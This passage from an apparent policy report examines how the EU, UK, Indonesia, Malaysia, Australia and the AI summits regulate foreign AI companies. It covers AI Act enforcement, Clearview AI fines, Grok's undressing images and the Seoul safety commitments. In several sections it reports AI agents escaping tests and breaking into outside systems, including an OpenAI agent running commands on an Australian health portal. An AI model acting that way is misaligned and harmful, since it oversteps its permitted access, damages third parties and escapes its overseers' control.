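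The fine is a weaker deterrent for fast-growing companies because its ceiling depends on the previous year's turnover. A company that triples its revenue every year risks at most about 1% of its current revenue. Collection could also be difficult, since American courts generally do not enforce foreign fines. Anthropic has subsidiaries in the EU that the authorities can reach, but if a company had no subsidiaries or assets there, the Commission would have to resort to barring it from the EU market.

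### The first four months of enforcement

The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. By then there was an obvious case to investigate. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had broken into three outside organisations during security tests. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, a misconfiguration at Anthropic's testing partner had given Claude real internet access when it should have been in a simulation.

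The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. The requests were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that, for some AI systems, a company does not have to answer a "simple" request. However, Article 101 allows a fine if a model provider fails to comply with a request under Article 91.

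More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received information requests from the EU, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, later said that about 10 companies with the most advanced models had to answer questions about safety, and about 20 had to answer questions about copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The Commission at first would not name the recipients. On 9 October Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

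The safety questions covered how companies protect their models from theft by people or other AI systems, what they did with outside evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which relays Euractiv's report, adds that the Commission skipped some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but that the AI Office found these insufficient.

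The Commission sent a second round of questions on 6 November, to OpenAI and Anthropic alone. It asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen explained that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing.

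Both companies replied on 24 November. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources as saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the answers. Four months in, the Commission had used Article 91 twice and had announced no evaluation, ordered measure or fine. This was slow compared with Lutnick's letter, but not for EU enforcement. The Commission's first cases under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, also produced no fines in their first year.

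### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

If the Commission opens proceedings, the companies have a serious defence. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers cited by Constantin argue that this exemption covers the summer's tests. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official answers that the Act applies once a model gets out of testing and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggest instead that the incidents may count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

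Article 55 gives the risk-assessment theory some support, because it requires providers to reduce risks that come from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. But a defence lawyer can reply that the exemption limits the whole Act, so Article 55 applies only once a model reaches the market. A company would find the exemption harder to invoke if the model was already on sale when the company tested it.

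Companies use their most capable models internally before they sell them, and if the lawyers are right, the EU cannot regulate them during that period. A company's home state has less of this problem because its authority over the company does not depend on where the company sells its products.

### The Brussels effect

EU rules have often spread beyond Europe without a treaty. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, called this the Brussels effect in a 2012 article and a 2020 book of the same name. A company that must meet a strict European standard may find it cheaper to meet that standard everywhere than to run two versions of its product. Bradford argues that this happens under five conditions: a large market, the capacity to regulate it, strict rules, regulated targets that cannot easily move away, and a product that cannot be economically split by region.

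Big technology companies mostly follow EU rules, which Virkkunen has attributed to the size of Europe's market. That market is less dominant in AI than in cars or chemicals, however, because American businesses pay for so much of the computing.

Regulatory capacity is weaker. Agence Europe reported in June 2026 that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Christoph cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the supervision of general-purpose models alone should have at least 160 staff by 2030. The Commission has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser and opened a channel for whistleblowers (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). It also enforces these rules itself, which avoids the delays of relying on 27 national regulators. But in an open letter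 summarised by Uuk, Pour Demain and others complain that the most demanding duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

As written, the rules for frontier models are strict, and more detailed than any federal rules that bind the same companies in the United States. The condition that the target of regulation cannot easily move elsewhere also holds. A bank can escape a financial rule by moving capital, but an AI company cannot move its European customers, and under Article 2, training its models elsewhere does not exempt it from the rules.

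Few companies would split their product by training a second frontier model for Europe, because training one is expensive. Tests, documents and security measures also apply to the model as a whole. If OpenAI evaluates a model to meet EU rules, the results are just as valid in Brazil, and better security for the weights protects them against theft from anywhere. The Brussels effect seems likely here, though it is hard to measure because the companies were already doing some of this work under their own policies.

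### A different model, a late one, or none

A company can vary access by region much more easily than it can vary training. It can give Europeans the same model with stricter filters or fewer features, or launch there later. Google opened its Bard chatbot to most of the world in May 2023 but to the EU only in July, after Ireland's privacy regulator had raised questions. Meta went further in 2024, when its licence for Llama 3.2 withheld the image-processing versions from people and companies based in the EU, although nearly everyone else could have them. Both disputes predated the AI Act's frontier rules and had more to do with privacy, but the same methods would work against those rules.

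Unlike the June order, the AI Act applies according to where a model is marketed, not users' nationality, so a company could mostly keep a model outside the Act by blocking access from the EU. Some use in Europe would continue, for instance when a European product runs on a model that its maker has withheld from Europe. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, the firm that brings such a product to the EU takes on the duties of the model's provider, which few firms could fulfil for a model they did not train.

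A delay loses the company some sales and harms Europeans more than it might seem. Anthropic had a successor to Mythos 5 within about three months, so a three-month wait would keep Europe roughly one model behind. A hospital may tolerate this, but a bank that has to defend itself against attackers who have the newest model may not. Delay is probably the threat that companies can use most easily, because it costs them little, is reversible and is easy to blame on the regulator.

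The Act still has some use. If a company withholds a dangerous model from Europe because of it, Europeans are protected from some of the model's risks, though they also lose its benefits. But the company has not changed what it does elsewhere, and an attacker in another country can still use the model against a European target.

### Pressure from Washington

The Trump administration treats European technology rules as a trade dispute. In February 2025 Trump threatened to retaliate for EU fines on American technology companies, and at the Paris AI summit Vice President JD Vance criticised international rules as onerous. Around the same time, the Commission announced that it would drop a planned AI liability directive. Virkkunen said the EU was deregulating to become more competitive, not at America's request, according to Portfolio's account of an interview in the *Financial Times*.

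The threats then became more specific. In August 2025 Trump promised tariffs and limits on chip exports for countries that kept digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. The Commission replied that the EU had a sovereign right to regulate economic activity on its territory. In September it fined Google €2.95 billion for abusing its position in advertising technology, and Trump responded by threatening an investigation under Section 301, the American law that permits tariffs against unfair trade practices. In December the Office of the US Trade Representative named European companies, including Mistral, that could face fees or restrictions in return.

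It is hard to know how much this has influenced Brussels. The EU is still fining American companies. Fortune (2026) reported that its fines on Big Tech came to billions of euros within about a week in late July 2026. Its powers over frontier models also took effect on the planned date. Virkkunen has pointed out that several American states are investigating the AI incidents too, which makes it harder to present a European case as an attack on American business. Even so, a formal case against OpenAI and Anthropic would be the first under the Act to really test these assurances.

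### The Act's own postponements

The EU has also delayed some of the Act's rules without a trade war forcing it to. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, partly because the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. The rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026. The package moved them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems inside regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

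The postponement did not change the rules for frontier AI, and the same package bans systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, starting on 2 December 2026. (The Commission is investigating Grok under the Digital Services Act instead.) The Omnibus is therefore weak evidence that the EU has become more lenient toward frontier AI, though it does give companies some reason to hope that deadlines they dislike will be postponed.

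### Dependence on the models it regulates

Europe also needs what these companies sell. *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the Commission's cybersecurity plan of July 2026 consisted mostly of recommendations and relied on negotiated access to American models. The plan, which the Council of the EU published, acknowledges that companies develop frontier capabilities mainly outside the Union. Weeks earlier, the American order on Anthropic's models had shown the possible consequences of this dependence.

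Before August, the EU had only the access to models that companies chose to give. OpenAI offered the Commission its newest model, while Anthropic had met officials several times without making a similar offer, according to Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access*. Anthropic did offer Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Virkkunen's long-term answer is to build European models faster. Her more immediate answer, Agence Europe reported in June, was that companies would have to give the AI Office access where necessary from August.

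That power has not yet conflicted with an American order. Lutnick's June letter contained no known exception for European regulators, but he withdrew the licence requirement a month before the Commission's powers began. If Washington issued a similar order now and the AI Office demanded access under Article 92, Anthropic would risk a European fine if it refused and American criminal penalties if it complied.

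## Other host states: Clearview AI, Grok and OpenAI's breach in Australia

Most host states have a much smaller market than the European Union and no equivalent of its AI Office, but they have still acted against foreign AI companies, usually under privacy or online-safety laws written for other products. The results vary widely. European regulators have fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, nearly €100 million, and it appears to have paid nothing. After Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, new restrictions followed within days, though other governments were also pressing for them. Australia learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website only because OpenAI sent an email about it almost twelve weeks later.

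### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Clearview's software collects photographs of faces from public web pages and converts each face into numbers that describe its geometry. Lupa.cz's *60 miliard tváří* explains that a police officer can upload a picture of a suspect and get back matching photographs, with links to the pages they came from. The company says it has collected more than 60 billion images. Many of them show Europeans who have probably never heard of the company.

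The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies outside the EU if they monitor the behaviour of people inside it, and it forbids most uses of biometric data without consent. Regulators in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands each found Clearview in breach. Their fines total nearly €100 million, according to TRT World's *Austria becomes latest battleground against Clearview AI*. The Dutch regulator imposed €30.5 million in September 2024. It said Clearview had lost its right to appeal because it never objected to the decision, according to TRT World's *Dutch watchdog levies fine on Clearview over 'illegal database' of faces*. The regulator also threatened up to $5.6 million in further penalties if the breaches continued.

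The main evidence that Clearview has not paid is an October 2025 statement by noyb, the privacy group that also complained about Scale AI. noyb is Clearview's opponent, but no regulator appears to have announced a payment, and Clearview had little reason to make one. When a company refuses to pay a fine, the regulator normally goes to a court, which can freeze a bank account, seize property or redirect money that local customers owe. Clearview has no establishment in the EU, so a European court would have little to seize, and American courts are unlikely to help. Further penalties increase the debt but do not make it easier to collect.

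The GDPR anticipates this problem by requiring a company like Clearview to appoint a representative in the EU, much as the AI Act does for model providers. Clearview has never appointed one, and Lupa.cz notes that this makes enforcement harder.

noyb has therefore tried criminal law. It filed a complaint in Austria, where some breaches of the GDPR are crimes, and executives could in principle go to prison. This might worry a person more than a fine worries a company. But like the French officer in the *Lotus* case, the executives would have to come ashore first.

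### The argument over British jurisdiction

In May 2022 the British privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined Clearview £7.5 million and issued an enforcement notice. This time the company appealed, arguing that British law did not apply because its only customers were police and security agencies outside the UK and the EU, and their contractors. In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal agreed and overturned the fine (DLA Piper, *ICO v Clearview*, 2025).

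The Upper Tribunal overturned that decision on 6 October 2025. It reasoned that Clearview's clients use the service to identify people and analyse their behaviour, which brings the company within the law's rule on monitoring. On this view, the rule depends on where the people in the photographs are, so a company cannot avoid it by selling the results elsewhere. The tribunal did not decide whether the fine was justified. A&O Shearman's *Upper Tribunal finds in favour of ICO* explains that this question went back to the First-tier Tribunal.

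Clearview then obtained permission to appeal, according to a December update to ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes the dispute using the written argument of Privacy International, a charity that supports the ICO. Clearview denies that it monitors anyone's behaviour, or that its work is connected closely enough to its clients' monitoring for the regulation to apply. It also argues that services to foreign police and security agencies fall outside the regulation in any case. Privacy International replies that only governments have state immunity, and that a private company does not acquire it by having them as customers. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

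If Clearview loses, the First-tier Tribunal will consider the fine itself, more than four years after the ICO imposed it. If the ICO wins there too, it will have a valid claim to £7.5 million but will face the same difficulty collecting it as the Dutch.

Curiously, Clearview ignored a fine of €30.5 million but then sent lawyers to London to fight a much smaller one. Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that the company argued an order to delete data could end its business. Its lawyers may have been exaggerating, since no British official can delete anything from a server in the United States. But the company may expect a final judgment from a respected court to put off customers or help people who sue it elsewhere.

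People in the United States can at least take Clearview to court. In June 2024, the company settled a group of American privacy lawsuits for what lawyers valued at more than $50 million. Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* reports that a federal appeals court has since thrown out the settlement, partly because no representative of the nationwide class had agreed to its "meager" benefits. The American claimants have not been paid either, but the dispute is over the terms of the deal, not whether an American court can make Clearview pay.

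Most frontier AI companies have more to lose in Europe than Clearview does. Musk's social network X, for example, has European users and advertisers. After the European Commission fined it €120 million in December 2025 over other matters, X drew up a plan to comply, which the Commission approved in July 2026, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also have European business to lose. A developer that trained on Europeans' data but had no office in Europe and sold only to Americans would have as little to lose there as Clearview.

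### How Grok changed in January 2026

Grok is available as a separate app and as an account on X, where users can give it instructions in public posts. In late 2025 and early 2026, people discovered they could post a photograph of a real person and have Grok edit it to show that person undressed. Many of the victims were children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

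Governments reacted within days of one another:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 January | Ofcom, the British media regulator, asks X for an explanation by 9 January |
| 10 January | Indonesia blocks Grok |
| 11 January | Malaysia blocks Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation of X |
| 14 January | California's attorney general announces an investigation of xAI; X announces restrictions on Grok |
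| 21 January | X meets Malaysian officials |
| 23 January | Malaysia lifts its block |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens an investigation |
| 1 February | Indonesia announces that it is restoring access on conditions |
| 3 February | The ICO opens an investigation of X and xAI |

On 14 January, X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, and that X would stop users from creating images of people in bikinis or underwear where such images are illegal. The Star's *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026) reported that X described the editing ban as applying to all users. But an Associated Press report, published by PBS as *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (2026), described the ban as applying only where such editing is illegal. xAI restricted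 the separate Grok app at about the same time.

The restrictions did not fully work. Reuters found that Grok kept producing sexualised images even when users told it that the people shown had not consented, according to *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026).

### What the blocks achieved

Indonesia blocked Grok on a Saturday and X gave way the following Wednesday, but X was also under other pressures that may explain its decision. In the same few days, Ofcom opened a case that could end in a fine of 10% of X's worldwide revenue. The European Commission had just ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. California, where xAI has offices and staff, began investigating on the day X announced its decision. X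 also faced very damaging publicity, as newspapers around the world reported on a chatbot that undressed children in images.

The Malaysian case gives some idea of how much the blocks added. Malaysia suspended Grok and appointed lawyers to begin unspecified legal proceedings, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Malaysia lifts suspension on Musk’s Grok chatbot* (2026). It restored access after X confirmed that the required safeguards were in place, according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026). X had announced its main restrictions a week before it met Malaysian officials. Malaysia may have obtained some extra measures at the meeting, but X seems mostly to have assured the officials that it had done what it had already promised everyone.

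X also conceded little, because Grok could lose its ability to undress strangers in images and still do nearly everything that people pay for. If Indonesia had been alone in objecting, X could have left Grok blocked there and changed nothing anywhere else. My best guess is that publicity and the larger regulators were mostly responsible for the worldwide change, and that the blocks added to a sense that the situation was getting out of control.

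The blocks did keep Grok away from most people in Malaysia for 12 days and in Indonesia for about three weeks, while Ofcom was still collecting evidence. They also forced X to ask for access to be restored. It wrote to Indonesia's communications minister with a list of planned measures, including technical safeguards, limits on some features and a procedure for responding to incidents. ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions* quotes the official in charge as promising to check these measures continuously and to block Grok again if X broke its commitments. Indonesia thus obtained written commitments and a simple way to punish breaches, but it still relied partly on X for information about what was happening inside the system.

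Ofcom cannot act so fast because it has to persuade a court that blocking a site is appropriate and proportionate. Ofcom (2026) said in February that it was unlikely to seek such orders routinely because of their effect on freedom of expression. That concern is reasonable, since a ministry that can block a chatbot over a weekend can probably block a newspaper just as quickly.

### The unfinished investigations

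None of the three European investigations had produced a published decision by early December. In October Ofcom announced that it had gathered its evidence and would now decide whether X had broken the law. If it thinks X has, it must issue a provisional decision and let X respond before making a final one. By October Ofcom had also narrowed the case to illegal content and users' complaints. It had discovered during the investigation that some users could see pornography on X without proving they were adults, but it dropped that part of the case after X fixed the problem.

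The Commission's case was also undecided when Vergnolle wrote about it on 3 December. She thinks the Digital Services Act should have exposed the problem before January. The Act requires X to assess the risks of its service every year. None of the three reports X had produced mentioned Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item." In her view, X had to include Grok, either as part of its service or as a related system. If she is right, the EU already had a rule suited to finding the problem, but X decided which of its own products the rule covered.

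British law had a different gap. The Online Safety Act covers services where users share material with one another, search engines and publishers of pornography. It mostly does not cover a chatbot that makes a picture for one user without searching the web, unless the picture is pornographic. Ofcom therefore could not investigate how the separate Grok app created illegal images. But talks with Ofcom led the company (by then called SpaceXAI) to stop people with British internet addresses from making or viewing pornography with Grok's image tools, and to stop its "companion" chatbots from having sexually explicit conversations with British users.

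Ofcom obtained changes to a product it had little legal power over, while its formal case against X remained undecided. It probably helped that the two services belonged to the same group and that the government was considering how to regulate chatbots. But the changes apply only in Britain, and a company can back out of an informal agreement more easily than it can reverse changes made under an order.

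### OpenAI's agent in an Australian health portal

Indonesia and Ofcom could at least see what Grok was doing, because its users posted the pictures publicly. Australia had no such public evidence when an OpenAI agent got into a government server.

OpenAI had instructed the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages, which the government released in November, to reconstruct what followed. The agent tried to get non-public data from Australia's health statistics institute and failed. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through its public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal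 program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

The access happened early in the morning of 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. OpenAI discovered it while reviewing billions of test and training runs after its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and had recorded it internally by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, at 2:42 am on 10 September Australian time, 83 days after the access. OpenAI had known for at least 29 of those days.

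The email went to an address where members of the public can report security problems, and nobody at the agency read it for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach on 19 September, nine days after the email. In the meantime, the agency's head of information security had planned to seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything without the government's consent. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public about the breach in the last week of September. Australia therefore caused some of the delay, though OpenAI caused most of it.

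### The hearing and the missing powers

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, opened his appearance before a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October with an apology. The company's head, Sam Altman, had declined to attend, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone, and had since learned to give notice even with partial information.

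Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. He also described the intrusion as "not super-sophisticated", which reflects poorly on the agency that missed it. Albanese had already asked investigators to examine why government systems failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

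Australia had some ways to check OpenAI's account of the breach. Once it knew where to look, Services Australia could compare its own server logs with that account, and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, could ask OpenAI's staff questions. Parliament could hold a public inquiry, and the government could consider whether the intrusion was a crime. But computer-crime laws generally assume a person who intends to break in, and it is unclear how they apply when a company's software breaks in against the company's wishes.

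Australia does not seem to have had a law that required OpenAI to report the breach promptly. Its data breach notification scheme covers personal information, and OpenAI had found no sign that the agent took any. In a written briefing prepared for the minister on 18 September, officials stated that the incident had no regulatory implications. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes a related gap identified by an audit the year before. Services Australia could not compel outside companies to share information about breaches affecting credentials it had issued, such as Medicare numbers. The same audit found that the agency had itself taken 50 days or more to report 71% of its notifiable breaches to the privacy regulator, compared with OpenAI's 29 days.

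Australia also had no power to inspect OpenAI's records, and it is unclear how useful such a power would have been. According to Information Age, OpenAI said the week before the hearing that it was searching about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, using about 7,000 dedicated chips at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. An ordinary regulator could not repeat that search, but it could check a sample or ask how the company had searched, which would still be better than waiting for the company to notify it by email.

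The government set up a taskforce, ordered a forensic investigation and asked for the portal's data to be moved to a newer system. It is considering a duty to report AI-related cyber incidents and plans AI safety legislation for 2027. Kwon said OpenAI would welcome mandatory reporting. By then the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, so many other governments presumably depend on the same kind of email. This is one reason for the calls to make reporting international.

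A reporting duty would help with the 29 days but not with the eight weeks before that, when OpenAI apparently did not know either. Even in the EU, which already has such a duty, officials learned of some incidents from the press.

### Regulating the businesses that use the models

A more optimistic view of host states starts from the companies that use AI models rather than the ones that build them. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance*, call these users deployers. A deployer adapts an existing model to some purpose. For example, a bank might use Claude to answer customers' questions, or a clinic might use GPT to summarise patients' notes.

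Nearly every country has deployers, even if it has no frontier developer. Deployers have offices, staff and bank accounts in the country, so the state can punish them without help from the US government. Most also cannot leave. A clinic in Nairobi depends on patients who live there, so if Kenya forbids it to use a certain model for diagnosis, it will have to use another model or none.

Hacker and colleagues add that the market for AI applications will probably have many firms, including small ones. A few giants can share an interest in weak enforcement, but a small firm that has paid to comply with a rule wants its competitors to comply too, and may sue or report them. The state can also compete for experts, because it is not bidding against the salaries of a frontier company. This assumes the market stays competitive, and they advise governments to concentrate on preventing a few firms from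 taking it over.

The influence on the developer is indirect. If enough customers need a model that meets a certain rule, the developer has a commercial reason to supply one. Deployers may also want the developer regulated, because they want safer products and someone to share the liability. But a small firm usually has to accept the developer's standard contract, and it cannot inspect the model. A state that punishes a clinic for a fault in GPT may just be punishing the easiest party to reach. Hacker and colleagues concede that deployers cannot deal with every risk from general-purpose models, and that most states will find it hard to enforce rules against the developers. They therefore recommend that states work together on international standards.

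European regulators used this approach against Clearview with limited success. In 2021 Sweden's privacy regulator fined the Swedish police for using the service, and the Dutch regulator later warned companies in the Netherlands that they could not use it either. By the time of the British litigation, Clearview said it had no clients in the UK or the EU. Europeans therefore had some protection from their own police and employers. But Clearview kept collecting images of their faces for police forces elsewhere, and European regulators no longer had any local deployers to act against.

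Grok had no separate local deployer. X and xAI belonged to the same group, and people used the chatbot directly, as most people use ChatGPT. Governments had to look for other businesses in their territory that the service relied on. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) explains that Ofcom can ask a court to order internet providers to block a site, or payment companies and advertisers to stop dealing with it. When the EU's ban on "nudifier" tools took effect in December, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they protect users from such tools, according to Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect*. This extends the argument from deployers to intermediaries, but the argument is weaker for some of them, because an Indonesian internet provider has to obey the ministry, while Apple and Google are also American multinationals with good lawyers.

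The argument helps least with the Australian breach. OpenAI's agent was in an internal test, and Services Australia was a victim rather than a customer, so a rule for Australian businesses that use ChatGPT would not have applied. The government could still use its position as a buyer by refusing to let any department buy from an AI company that does not promise, in the contract, to report every intrusion into an Australian government system within a day or two. If the company broke the promise, Australia could cancel the contract without having to collect a fine in San Francisco. Cancelling would also harm the departments that had come to rely on the product, so the threat would be more believable if they could easily switch to a competitor. The government would also have to give companies a better address for these reports than a public inbox that staff check once a day.

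## The AI summits and the promises companies made there

Australia learned of its breach from an email that OpenAI chose to send. At the AI summits, governments try to get information and promises from companies like OpenAI in advance, but they have no power there to compel either. Ministers, heads of government and company chiefs have met at four summits since 2023. According to TIME, the summits began as a place for governments to coordinate against threats from advanced AI.

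### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

| Summit | Who signed the main government text | Who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | – |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries, including the United States | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China | United States, UK |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and two international organisations, including the United States and China | – |

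Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published safety policies before the first summit, held in Britain, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. In their summit declaration, governments recognised that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. In Seoul, governments promised to develop shared thresholds for severe risk before the next summit, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. A shared threshold might specify how much help with a biological weapon a model can give before it needs special safeguards. The next summit, in Paris, did not produce any shared thresholds.

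The Paris summit focused more on investment and less on danger. The United States and the UK refused to sign its declaration. The UK said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough to address national security.

The New Delhi summit was the first held in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). More than 100 countries took part, and the focus moved further from AI's hazards to spreading its benefits (*Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, 2026). The declaration contained no concrete commitments (Daily Sabah, 2026, *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps*), which may be why the United States could sign it a year after refusing to sign the one in Paris. Companies made some new voluntary promises, such as sharing anonymised data on how people use AI and testing models in more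 languages.

The number of signatories has tripled since the Bletchley summit, but governments promised less in New Delhi than a much smaller group of governments did in Seoul. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, and four more had joined by the following February. The signatories included all the leading American developers, as well as Mistral, the Chinese company Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed. No single country's law covers all the signatories as domestic companies.

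Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it would deal with severe risks from its models, by the Paris summit. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sets out what the company has to do:

- Assess a model's risks before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
- Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and explain how it chose them.
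- Describe the safeguards that will keep risks below those thresholds.
- Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. If no safeguard can keep the risk below it, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Anthropic's framework, for example, set a threshold for models that could significantly help someone with an ordinary science degree to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. If tests showed that a model had reached this threshold, Anthropic had to strengthen its protection against theft and misuse.

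The company chooses its own thresholds, tests its own models and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. Its home government may contribute to the thresholds "as appropriate". The company should also share with "trusted actors" the details that are too sensitive to publish. The text names home governments as an example of these actors but does not mention host states. The company can change its approach if it publicly explains why. Nobody was given the job of collecting the frameworks, judging them or responding if a company never produced one.

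### Who published a framework

Only four companies had published safety frameworks by September 2024, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). The approaching deadline seems to have prompted more companies to publish. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, keeps a running list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In March 2025, a month after the Paris summit, the list included 11 of the 20 signatories, though xAI's framework was still a draft. NVIDIA published later, bringing the total to 12.

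According to METR, six signatories had still not published a framework in December 2025: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. METR also says that IBM had only summarised its existing practices and that Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework in mid-2026. All three Chinese signatories missed the deadline, as did Mistral, which is based in Paris, where the summit was held. None of the companies that missed the deadline appears to have faced any consequences.

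The Seoul text describes halting both the development and the deployment of a model, but some companies' frameworks don't cover both. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the 12 frameworks. Nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only six companies did both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42.

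### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Companies received between 0 and 100% on each criterion, and a firm promise ("we will") earned more than a vague one ("we may consider"). Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI had 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%.

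These scores are low partly because they measure a new industry against very old ones. But a company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would score 54%, so most companies could do much better without inventing anything. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, which makes it hard for an outsider to show that a company has accepted too much.

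Stelling and colleagues scored what the companies wrote, and the companies' practice can be better or worse. At xAI it was worse. Its framework promised to share test results, but it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document that reports them. xAI's draft framework also set specific thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded those for hacking. The final framework, published in August, left the thresholds out.

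The most recent grades are in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside experts reviewed evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, though not every expert graded every subject. For their safety frameworks, the companies received:

| Company | Grade |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| Meta | C- |
| xAI | D |
| Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | D- |
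| DeepSeek, Mistral | F |

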